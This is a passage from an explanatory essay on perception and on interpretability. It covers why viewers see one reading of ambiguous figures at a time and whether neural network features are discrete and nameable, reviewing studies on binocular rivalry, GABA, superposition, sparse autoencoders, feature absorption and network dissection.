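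The network represents "cube facing left" as a pattern across eight units, each of which represents only a corner, and has no single unit for the whole percept. The connections make the two percepts mutually exclusive. Rumelhart and colleagues used the cube to illustrate that large-scale interpretations can be properties of whole networks, and did not offer the network as a serious account of how people see the cube. Since the units don't fatigue, the network never switches percepts once it has settled.

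### Cells that follow the percept

If percepts compete in the brain, some cells should change their activity when the percept changes, even though the image stays the same. Earlier researchers trained monkeys to pull or release a lever to report what they saw during binocular rivalry. About 20% of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, changed their activity with the report, as did about 90% of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. However, those cells might have responded to the decision to report or to the lever movement.

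Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, tracked what viewers saw without asking them to report it. They showed a face to one eye and an object such as a taco to the other, and added a small spot to each image. The spots kept jumping to new positions, and viewers only had to keep looking at the spot. Since viewers mostly see one image at a time, they follow that image's spot, and their eye movements show which image they see. In six people who also pressed buttons, the percept inferred from eye movements was correct on 93% of trials.

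Hesse and Tsao then recorded from two face-responsive patches of inferotemporal cortex in two monkeys that had never learned to report a percept. In the first patch, 57% of 348 selective cells followed the percept in the expected direction. In the second, which is further along the visual pathway, 73% of 210 did. A computer program correctly identified the current percept from the cells' activity 78% of the time on average, compared with 95% when the researchers physically swapped the images.

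These cells still carried information about the suppressed image. One weighted combination of their activities could be used to decode what the monkey saw, and another combination of the same cells could be used to decode the image it did not see. This differs from an outcome in which the winning percept is at 1 and the losing percept is at 0. In the terms used for artificial networks, the two kinds of information lie along different directions rather than in separate units.

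Recordings from people are rarer because they require electrodes in the brain. Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, recorded from four neurosurgical patients in an area that responds to the shapes of objects. In one experiment, they showed a face to one eye and then suddenly showed a place to the other, which made the patient stop seeing the face. Cells that fired more for the face reduced their firing as much as when the researchers actually removed the face, although some cells did not follow the percept. During binocular rivalry, the activity began to indicate the new percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient reported it.

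These recordings show that activity in the visual cortex tracks the percept, but they can't show that one group of cells suppresses the other. The activity of the two groups would also alternate if a third area switched them on in turn.

### Evidence from the chemistry of inhibition

Another approach is to measure inhibition itself. In the two-unit model with φ = 1.5, if the inhibition strength β rises from 2 to 2.3, the winning unit has to fall to 0.43 before the losing unit comes back, and the first percept lasts about 60% longer. Above β = 2.5, the percept never switches. So people with stronger inhibition between percepts should generally switch more slowly.

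GABA is the brain's main inhibitory chemical messenger, and researchers can estimate how much of it a brain region contains with a type of scan called magnetic resonance spectroscopy. *Investigating the neurochemistry of the human visual system using magnetic resonance spectroscopy*, a review, describes several groups' findings that healthy people with more GABA in the visual part of the brain tended to have slower switching, longer percepts or stronger suppression. One of these groups, van Loon and colleagues, used three tasks, including binocular rivalry and an ambiguous moving shape. But Sandberg and colleagues found no correlation for ambiguous motion, and *Seeing Double* cites an analysis by the same group suggesting that some of the earlier correlations were overestimates or even false positives.

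Other results fit the prediction less well:

- **Drugs:** substances that boost GABA's effects reduce the time people spend seeing a mixture of the two images, but don't consistently change how often they switch, according to *Visual cortex cTBS increases mixed percept duration*.
- **Age:** *Occipital GABA levels in older adults* reports that GABA in the visual cortex was related to performance on two tasks thought to depend on inhibition, but only when the researchers pooled all ages. Older people had more GABA, so other effects of age might explain the relation.
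- **Migraine:** if people with migraine have weaker inhibition, as one theory holds, they should switch faster. *Excitation-Inhibition Imbalance in Migraine* notes that they don't, and if anything they switch less often.

The migraine result might be evidence against the theory of migraine rather than the theory of rivalry. GABA has many functions in the visual cortex, and the total amount in a region is a poor measure of how strongly the cells for one percept inhibit the cells for another. Together, these studies give some support to the idea that inhibition affects rivalry, but very little to any particular theory of how the cells are wired.

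### Visual cortex or frontal lobes

Scientists also disagree about which brain areas resolve the competition between percepts. A popular view is that frontal and parietal areas, which help direct attention and make decisions, determine the percept. Vanderbilt University's *Interpreting ambiguous visual information is surprisingly low level brain function* (2015) describes a study by Jan Brascamp, Randolph Blake and colleagues that challenges this view. In a brain-scanning experiment that Hesse and Tsao discuss, many of the frontal changes that accompany a switch disappeared when people no longer had to report it. This suggests that much of the frontal activity results from reporting a switch and doesn't cause the switch.

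*The No-Report Paradigm* disputes this conclusion, arguing that none of the classic studies without reports unambiguously shows that frontal activity is just a by-product of reporting. The 1.5-second lead in Vanhoyland and colleagues' patients doesn't settle the matter, because people take time to notice and report a change, and the electrodes were only in the visual cortex.

The dispute matters for the inhibition hypothesis because a frontal area that selected one percept could also suppress the other, so the percepts wouldn't need to inhibit each other directly. Koralus points out that many models already include a third network of this kind, which might, for example, allow only a fixed number of units to be active at once.

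Competition within the visual system seems to happen at more than one level. Gershman and colleagues describe two experiments. In the first, researchers rapidly swapped two flickering patterns between the eyes, and a viewer's percept outlasted many swaps, so the patterns seemed to be competing. In the second, researchers swapped the images once, just after the viewer reported seeing only one of them, and the viewer immediately saw the other image, so the eyes seemed to be competing. Both eyes see the same drawing in the duck-rabbit, so competition between the eyes can't explain why the percept switches. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on binocular rivalry as a guide to ambiguous figures.

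### Switching as sampling

Gershman and colleagues propose that perception alternates because the visual system is estimating how probable each interpretation is, given the image and the viewer's background assumptions. An exact calculation would usually take too long, so on their account the system samples interpretations one after another and spends more time on the more probable ones. If a drawing were 70% likely to be a duck and 30% likely to be a rabbit, a viewer whose visual system sampled well would see the duck about 70% of the time in the long run.

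Gershman and colleagues' model of binocular rivalry infers a single scene from two conflicting images. Each point of the scene can match the left eye's image, match the right eye's, or fall somewhere in between, and the model can treat part of either eye's signal as faulty. Neighbouring points tend to have similar values. The model repeatedly goes through the points in random order and draws a new value for each, with probabilities that depend on its neighbours and on the images. The researchers counted a switch when at least nine tenths of the points came to match the other image more closely.

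This produces irregular switching without fatigue. Each point takes a random time to change, and many points have to change one after another before the whole percept does. The sum of these waiting times roughly follows a gamma distribution, as the durations of people's percepts do. In the model, as in people, a new percept often starts in one patch and spreads, and blends appear when both images are faint. Percepts are usually exclusive because scenes in between the two are improbable.

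The sampling account doesn't rule out inhibition. Gershman and colleagues say that they don't challenge the neural models, and they show that a simplified version of their sampler could run on a network of neurons in which some terms act like mutual inhibition. They do challenge the need for a separate fatigue process. They call their model a caricature, and it represents no animals or other objects, so applying it to the duck-rabbit would require a much richer account of what makes something look like a duck.

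### Koralus on the Necker cube

Koralus accepts that people see the Necker cube in two ways but denies that it is ambiguous in the linguist's sense. The word "bank" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings. In "John went to the bank and so did Bill", either both men went to a river bank or both went to a money bank, because a single use of the word can't have both meanings at once. By contrast, "the producer started the script" leaves open whether the producer was reading or writing it, and the listener fills in the detail.

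Most models of alternation treat percepts like the meanings of "bank", with a separate network for each percept and competition between them. Koralus argues that this is wrong for the Necker cube, because people can sometimes see one corner as pointing both towards and away from them at once. The artist Josef Albers made line drawings in which the central corners seem to point both ways. The philosopher Jay Atlas drew two Necker cubes that share corners, and viewers can see the cubes facing different ways. Rumelhart and colleagues' network has a strong inhibitory connection between the two units for each corner to prevent such percepts.

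Koralus also objects that separate detectors for the two directions would double the number of cells needed for corners, and that some simple drawings contain the same kinds of corner but hardly ever reverse. Koralus therefore proposes that the corner detectors signal depth but not its direction, and that attention then determines the direction by changing when the cells fire.

This seems a strong argument against absolute competition at each corner, although it depends on what viewers say they see in a few unusual drawings. It doesn't rule out weaker inhibition, and it doesn't apply to the duck-rabbit. Koralus thinks separate duck and rabbit units are plausible in that case, since any system for recognising animals probably needs both, and that inhibition between them might help the system classify images.

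### One object, one identity

People might also see only one percept at a time because of a general rule that one object has only one identity. Hesse and Tsao mention a related proposal for binocular rivalry, that the brain assumes two objects can't be in the same place. A viewer who knows that nothing is both a duck and a rabbit would have reason to settle on one, whether or not the two percepts inhibit each other.

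Experiments with two copies of a figure help distinguish this rule from a general conflict between "duck" and "rabbit". According to the Beckman Institute's *When a duck is also a rabbit* (2011), they began at a laboratory meeting where somebody drew two duck-rabbits on the board. Melinda Jensen, a graduate student, said she could see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit. Nobody else could until she told them to picture one eating the other.

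Jensen and Mathewson then tested 64 people with pairs of identical figures, using the duck-rabbit, the young/old woman and a figure that can be seen as a kangaroo or a whale. They told people about both readings first, but many still couldn't see the two copies differently. Most of those people could after a prompt such as "imagine the duck is about to eat the rabbit", often with a feeling of sudden discovery.

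Mathewson later found that "duck eats rabbit" worked, but describing the duck as "next to" the rabbit did not. A duck can be next to a rabbit on either side, whereas eating gives each copy a different role and shows which way the animals should face. As Mathewson explained in Medical Xpress (2018), the brain needs some way to tell the two alternatives apart.

A rule limited to single objects does not explain why people fail at first, and neither does inhibition limited to one patch of the visual field, because the copies are two objects in different places. Jensen and Mathewson attribute the failure to top-down processing, the influence of knowledge and expectation on what people see. Viewers may assume that two identical drawings show the same thing.

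### Why exclusivity does not imply inhibition

Suppose a viewer's brain represented the long shapes by a single continuous number, positive for a bill and negative for ears. The number can't be positive and negative at once, so the viewer would never see both at once, even though this brain would have no pair of units to inhibit each other.

Separate units don't have to inhibit each other either. Suppose the brain scores the drawing 0.6 for "duck" and 0.5 for "rabbit", and a later stage reports whichever score is higher. The viewer sees a duck. If a carrot in the background raises the rabbit's score to 0.7, the viewer sees a rabbit, but the duck's score is still 0.6.

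Conversely, mutual inhibition doesn't guarantee exclusivity. In the two-unit model without adaptation, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 makes both units settle at 0.67, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.67. Each would rise to 1 if the other were absent, so they inhibit each other, but both stay active.

Inhibition between rival units could explain why people see only one percept at a time, but seeing one at a time doesn't prove that the units inhibit each other. Inhibition is a good hypothesis for binocular rivalry, at least if the units are large, overlapping groups of cells, but for the duck-rabbit it rests mostly on analogy.

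## Whether a network's features are discrete

A duck feature can inhibit a rabbit feature only if a network has separate features in the first place. People who call a network's features discrete may mean any of three things:

- Each feature is either on or off, like a light switch.
- There is one correct list of the network's features, as there is one correct list of the chemical elements.
- Features have a fixed grain, so there is a fact about whether the network has a single feature for ears or separate ones for rabbit ears and cat ears.

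One of these can be true without the others. For example, a piano has a definite list of keys, but a pianist can play each one at any volume.

### The case for separate features

Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, much as cells are the basic units of living things. They called the proposal speculative and noted that one of Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells turned out to be badly wrong.

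Some of their best evidence came from curve detectors. When they adjusted an image to make one of these units as active as possible, curves appeared in it. The photographs that activated the unit most contained curves at the expected angle. Drawings of such curves activated it too, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. Units in later layers used the detectors to detect circles and spirals, as one would expect. The researchers also worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then set the weights of new detectors by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.

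This is about the strongest evidence one can get that a unit responds to only one thing, but some units clearly respond to several. The cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. The images that activate it most show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting something subtle they have in common. Olah and colleagues see such units as a major obstacle to understanding networks, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 different connections.

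So if networks have discrete features, these aren't always units.

### Three features in two units

Superposition would explain polysemantic units, and a small example shows how it works. Take a layer with two units whose activations can be negative, and give each of three features a direction 120° away from the other two:

- cat faces: (0.87, 0.5)
- car fronts: (−0.87, 0.5)
- cat legs: (0, −1)

The second unit has an activation of 0.5 for both a cat's face and a car's front, so it looks polysemantic on its own. The two units together still distinguish all three features. A feature's reading is the sum of each unit's activation times the matching number in the feature's direction, with a negative total replaced by zero. When the input is a cat's face, the cat-face reading is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 after rounding. The totals for the other two features are both −0.5, so their readings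 are 0.

The readings become less accurate when several features are present. A cat's face and a car's front together give activations of (0, 1) and readings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their true strength. If all three features are present, the activations add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty image. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so they have room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles. Features along these directions interfere with each other much less than these three do.

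The toy layer has a definite list of three features, even though it has only two units and neither unit represents just one feature. Most of the difficulties described below come from trying to recover that list from the activations alone.

### Switches and dials

Features seem to have an off state. One of InceptionV1's curve detectors has an activation of zero at roughly nine out of ten positions in ordinary photographs. When it is active, though, it can be active to any degree. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and they tend to come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated.

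A sparse autoencoder's codes are mostly zeros, partly because the method forces them to be. With K = 8, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the eight largest values and sets the ninth to zero even when that feature is weakly present. A sparse code is therefore poor evidence that the network itself switches features off.

### Ten curve detectors or one continuum

The most studied layer of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, with some gaps between the orientations they respond to. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's early layers. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. It is hard to say how many curve features the network has if a different method finds more of them.

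Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, and a dictionary can use only one direction at a time. With ten evenly spaced directions, no curve is more than 18° from the nearest one, and the worst squared error is sin² 18°, or about 10%. With 36 directions, the worst squared error is below 1%. The circle itself gives no reason to prefer ten directions to 36, so the number of "curve features" depends on how many directions the dictionary has available for curves.

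If the dictionary can combine two directions at a time, it needs only four, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. A curve at 30° is then 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1), with no error. But four directions at 10°, 100°, 190° and 280° would work as well, so there is no single correct set of four either.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tried a method that doesn't break up the circle of curve orientations. It groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active at once, but allows any combination of directions within an active block. In InceptionV1, one block was active for curves of every orientation. The researchers gave it 16 dimensions, but three patterns accounted for 89% of its variation as the curve turned. The largest, which accounted for 59%, repeats once per full turn of the curve, and the other two repeat two and three times. The researchers conclude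 that individual curve detectors, whether units or autoencoder directions, each show a slice of one continuous feature.

Because the method looks for blocks, finding one is weak evidence that the network has them. Still, the smooth loops inside this block are hard to explain if the detectors are unrelated. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues go further and call the multiplicity of autoencoder features an artefact of the autoencoder. That is plausible for the autoencoder's directions but not for the ten units, which formed in training without an autoencoder and each have their own weights to the next layer. The network seems best described as having ten units that sample one continuous feature.

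### Whether two dictionaries agree

If there is one correct list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders learn different features when they differ only in their seed, the setting that determines the random numbers training starts from. Even Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who defend a single list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that they have to explain this result.

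One response is to make the autoencoder more consistent. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) require each direction in their dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, which gives much the same dictionary on every run. This consistency is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the dictionary is correct, because the requirement itself limits which dictionaries the autoencoder can learn.

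Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, think that many disagreements arise because the underlying features are continuous. A continuum can be divided in many equally good ways, as with the four directions on the circle, and the seed may determine which one an autoencoder finds. They tested the general idea on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose activations for days of the week, temperatures and years lie along smooth curves or surfaces. Autoencoders covered these with overlapping local detectors. Among the directions for years, some were active around particular decades, and others were active for years with the same last digit. The detectors were partly redundant, and together they used many more directions than the shape required. This evidence is about text, but the argument about circles applies equally to the orientation of a curve.

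Dictionaries of different sizes disagree too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions. They used a technique they call stitching:

1. Take a direction from a larger dictionary and add it to a smaller one.
2. Measure how well the smaller autoencoder now rebuilds the activations.
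3. If the error falls, the direction carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked.
4. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had this information and is now counting it twice. In that case, swap the new direction for the old ones that resemble it.

To save time, the researchers usually predicted whether a direction was new by using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions whose best match scored below 0.7 mostly turned out to be new. Of the 1,536 directions in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next size down, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

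A correct list of features could exist even though small dictionaries leave some out, as expected. A stronger objection to such a list is that large dictionaries also contain mixtures of features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" direction for the same image. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it matches the network's own representation less closely.

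The toy layer with cats and cars has the same problem. An image with both a cat's face and a car's front gave (0, 1). A dictionary that included (0, 1) as a fourth direction could rebuild that output with one active direction instead of the two that the correct list needs.

To find out how common such mixtures are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a smaller set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, another language model picked the original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

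The pieces captured only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so much of the "Einstein" direction may not be a mixture of these pieces. A meta-SAE would also produce pieces whether or not the network used them. But the pieces resembled the directions that an ordinary autoencoder of similar size found in the network's activations, which makes the result more convincing.

### Features that split and features that vanish

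As dictionaries grow, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. A "mathematics" feature might become separate "algebra" and "geometry" features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, had separate directions for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lower-case l. They consider such splitting fairly harmless because a researcher can easily find both directions and combine them.

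Chanin and colleagues were more worried about a direction that seemed to detect words starting with S. It scored 0.81 on a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, yet it was inactive on the word "short", where a direction specific to that word was active instead. They tested the effect of removing each direction while the model named the word's first letter. Removing the "short" direction had by far the largest effect. When they excluded the part of it that pointed along "starts with S", removing the rest made little difference, which indicated that the "short" direction had absorbed the first-letter feature.

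Sparsity explains why. The activations for "short" are p + s, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and s is whatever else is distinctive about "short". The natural dictionary contains p and s, and uses both to rebuild the activations exactly. An absorbing dictionary contains p and p + s, so it can rebuild them exactly using only p + s, which makes it sparser.

In one simulation, a broad feature was present in 25% of cases and a narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. The natural dictionary has a separate direction for each feature and uses an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 directions per case. In the absorbing dictionary, the narrow feature's direction also represents the broad feature. The broad direction is therefore used only in the 20% of cases where the broad feature occurs alone, which lowers the average to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The autoencoder learned the absorbing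 dictionary. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The explanation doesn't depend on language, so absorption probably happens in image networks too. A dictionary might have an "ear" direction that is inactive on rabbits because a "rabbit's ear" direction includes it. A researcher who checked only the ear direction on the duck-rabbit could wrongly conclude that the network had detected no ears.

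### An atomic theory of features

Peng and colleagues argue that a correct list can exist in spite of all this. They begin with a theorem, which they also verified with the proof checker Lean. Suppose that every list of activations is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M "atoms". Suppose also that the directions don't overlap too much, and that the atoms occur in every combination of K, with enough variety in their strengths. Then:

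- Any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds everything exactly, with at most K directions at a time, must be the same list.
- No dictionary of any size can manage with fewer than K at a time.
- A dictionary with fewer than M directions must, for some inputs, use at least 2K of them.

One example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and a word for "no sidewalk". Having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" is more efficient.

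The theorem assumes that activations are made of atoms in this way, and shows that there is then only one efficient list of them. Its requirement about variety matters because a single "blue square" direction works only if blue and square always come in the same proportion. If their strengths vary independently, that direction can't rebuild the activations exactly, and the dictionary needs separate directions for blue and square. Likewise, Chanin's simulation gave every feature a fixed strength, which makes absorption easy. The circle of orientations breaks the requirement in another way, because a curve never faces 0° and 180° at the same time, so rotated sets of directions could all be equally good.

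Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full list and only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle" for this case. If the atoms exist and the sparsity setting is right, a small dictionary will recover the most common atoms, and a larger one will keep these and add rarer ones. The theorem guarantees this for only a small share of the dictionary, but the share was much larger in their simulations.

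They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers, and trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 directions. In the dictionaries with 4,096 directions, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Across the same collections, no more than 15% of its directions were shared, and the median was 1%.

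These results are hard to reconcile with the view that dictionaries are arbitrary. But a "match" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so matching directions can be up to 46° apart. Chance matches are very unlikely with thousands of dimensions, though 46° is a lot to allow between two measurements of the same atom. The theory can also explain unmatched directions as mixtures, or as atoms that are too rare in one of the collections, so it is difficult to say what percentage of matches would have counted against it.

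The theory's one surprising prediction about splitting is that a broad feature that disappears as dictionaries grow should come back when they get larger still. This happened with a feature for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words on which the best "a" direction was active.

| Size of dictionary | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
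| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues compare the directions in smaller dictionaries to molecules because they combine several features. With room for only one direction, the autoencoder learns a blend of "a" and all its subtypes, which is active on the whole family. With room for a few more, it learns separate blends, such as "a" plus its subtype "ab", and none of them covers the whole family. With enough room, it learns "a" and "ab" separately. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more directions at a time, the drop in coverage at intermediate sizes disappeared, which suggests that overly strict sparsity causes much of the splitting.

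Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity isn't enough to prevent absorption. The two groups used different data. Chanin's autoencoders worked on individual words inside language models, and the published Gemma dictionaries his team examined had at most about 65,000 directions. The disagreement may therefore depend on whether broad and narrow features vary more independently in one setting than in the other.

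Even if the atomic theory is right, it doesn't fix how broad or specific a feature is. The largest dictionary for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs in which one feature was broader than the other. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The parts people see depend on scale in a similar way. A correct list of features could still exist, with entries at many levels.

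Almost all of this evidence comes from text. One of the two embedding models also accepts images, and some colour features the researchers found through text responded to pictures too. That is encouraging, but colours are simpler than parts such as beaks and ears, and an embedding of a whole text has no equivalent of image patches.

### Regions in an image network

For vision, the most detailed study is by Fel, Wang and colleagues. They examined DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without labels, and learned a dictionary of 32,000 directions from 1.4 million photographs. DINOv2 represents each image patch with 768 numbers, and the dictionary captures more than 88% of the variance in those numbers using about eight directions per patch.

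If the network simply packed in as many separate features as possible, each feature should be inactive on most patches, and the directions should be nearly at right angles to keep interference low. Much of the dictionary looked like this, but there were several exceptions:

- Three directions were active throughout the dataset. They represent whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image, so they work as dials with no off state.
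- Many directions formed clusters and pointed more nearly the same way than random directions would. A few pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite ways.
- Within one image, the patches formed a smooth, connected shape with few dimensions. This remained true after the researchers removed the information about position.

One proposal is that features are regions, each with a few prototypes at its corners. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who argued that concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything on a straight line between two members of a concept is also a member. For example, if an image patch shows part of a brown rabbit, one region might have prototypes for rabbit, cat and duck, and the patch might sit at 0.8 rabbit plus 0.2 cat. A second region, for colour, might add 0.9 brown plus 0.1 white, and a third might add a point for fluffy texture. Within each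 region, the weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The patch's activations are the sum of the points from the three regions.

Regions, unlike directions, have limits. An activation can grow indefinitely along a "rabbit" direction, but within a region the weight on rabbit can't exceed 1. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why steering, in which researchers add a direction to a network's activations to change its output, often stops working when they add too much of that direction. If duck and rabbit were corners of the same region, a patch of an ambiguous figure could lie halfway between them, and any increase in duck would have to reduce rabbit or some other corner, even if no duck unit inhibited a rabbit unit.

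Attention in transformers produces such shapes. A vision transformer mixes information between image patches with several "attention heads". Each head takes a weighted average of lists of numbers from the patches, with positive weights that add up to 1. This average always lies inside the shape whose corners are the lists being averaged, and the network then adds the heads' results together. But this is true of any transformer of this design, whatever it has learned, so it shows that the proposal is possible, not that the regions correspond to concepts like "animal".

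The direct evidence is more limited, and the researchers call it preliminary. They rebuilt the patches of single images as weighted averages of about ten prototypes, with no more error than the sparse autoencoder. However, they fitted the prototypes to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. They also found that a straight line between two patches' activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. The same would happen if the activations formed any curved shape.

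Regions also make it harder to find a single correct list of features. The sum of two shapes consists of every point you can get by adding a point in one to a point in the other. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. You couldn't tell from the hexagon alone whether it came from three features with two prototypes each or two features with three. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They hope that activations from earlier layers and the attention weights will help identify the regions.

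The atomic theory could explain some of the exceptions in DINOv2 differently. If two directions are molecules that share an atom, they will be similar, and such directions will form clusters. Among Peng and colleagues' directions for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 directions and 0.008 in one of about 131,000. The clusters in DINOv2 might therefore disappear in a larger dictionary that uses more than eight directions per patch. But this wouldn't explain the three directions that are always active.

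Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested continuous features on DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, using the blocks they had applied to curves. The region proposal has the same lead author, so this isn't an independent check. They compared how many bits blocks and single directions need to describe the network's activations to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits in specifying what is active. Choosing 8 directions out of 32 takes about 23 bits, but if the directions come in blocks of four, choosing 2 blocks out of 8 takes about 5. The description must also give the position within each active block, which adds bits. Overall, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the best block size was between two and four dimensions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

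The researchers rendered twelve digital models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, with the sun in different positions. One block's overall strength followed the actual amount of sunlight on the object, whatever the object was. In photographs of rabbits, they found one block for the ears and another for the face, and the eyes and nose occupied different places within the face block. On this account, "rabbit's face" is a feature that can be present or absent, but differences within it correspond to different positions in a continuous space.

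These findings are compatible with the atomic theory, because a few ordinary directions can also trace out a continuous shape if their activations vary together, as Peng and colleagues show for dates and colours. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can help distinguish the two accounts. If features are atoms, most directions in a small dictionary should reappear in a larger one, whereas slices of a continuum should be replaced by thinner slices. In text embeddings, 70% of the directions reappear, which favours atoms. The same comparison on DINOv2 or DINOv3 would help test whether features for ears and faces behave like features for words or more like the orientations of a curve.

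## Whether a network's features can be named

Even if a network has a definite list of features, people may not have words for them. And "this is a beak feature" can be a weak claim or a strong one, depending on how somebody has tested it. From weakest to strongest, it could mean that:

1. Someone can attach the label "beak" to the feature.
2. Different people, working separately, attach the same label.
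3. The label predicts how active the feature will be on new images.
4. Changing the named property, and nothing else, changes the feature's activation.

Suppose a feature is most active on photographs of ducks with orange bills, and everyone who looks at these photographs labels the feature "bill". On new photographs of ducks and ponds, the feature is active when a bill is visible and inactive when it isn't, so the label also passes the third test. But when a researcher recolours one of the bills grey, the activation drops to almost nothing, and a picture of an orange traffic cone activates the feature again. The feature responds to patches of orange, which the first three tests didn't reveal because bills and orange always appeared together in the photographs.

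### Matching units to a list of labels

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, automated the labelling with a method called network dissection. They applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional network, in a version that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and runways. For each unit, the method works like this:

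1. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the images. The positions above this threshold are the unit's region.
2. Use a second network to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The list includes objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the concept shares with the unit's region by the total area that the two cover between them.
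4. Label the unit with the concept that scores highest, and count it as a match if the score is at least 4%.

Suppose the images have a million positions, so the unit's region covers 10,000 of them. Trees cover 30,000 positions, and 8,000 of these are in the unit's region. Together the two cover 10,000 + 30,000 − 8,000 = 32,000 positions, so the score for "tree" is 8,000/32,000, or 25%. Leaves cover 12,000 positions, and 6,000 of these are in the region, so the score for "leaf" is 6,000/16,000, or 37.5%. The unit gets the label "leaf", even though trees cover more of its region.

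One unit matched "airplane" with a score of only 9.0%, but the 1% threshold limits how high rare things can score. Five of the 365 kinds of scene are about aviation. If planes filled a tenth of those pictures and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.14% of all positions, and no unit could score more than 14%. Bau and colleagues also tested the label on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs. Using only a cut-off on this unit's activation, they told planes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody had given the network the label "airplane" during training, so this is a good result for the third grade of nameability.

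The method can't find a concept that isn't on its list. If a unit responds to whiskers and the list has only "cat" and "head", the method will label the unit "head" or leave it unlabeled, and the wrong label would look just like a right one. The method also gives each unit only one name, so it would miss part of what the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 responds to. The second network makes mistakes too. Its own average score against the correct regions is 23.4% for objects, so a low match can result from its errors rather than from the unit.

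Bau and colleagues then switched off the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. This shows that the network uses these units, but it is weaker evidence that the names are right. A unit that detects smooth white surfaces would also help with ski resorts, and telling it apart from a snow unit would require altering the snow in the picture.

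Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the names. They altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and units for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active where there were none. The activations had changed a great deal, but what the photograph showed had not. This may be too harsh a test, since a detector that sometimes gives false alarms is still a detector. But it shows that "bed" describes what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs, not in every possible image.

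### Predicting activations without a name

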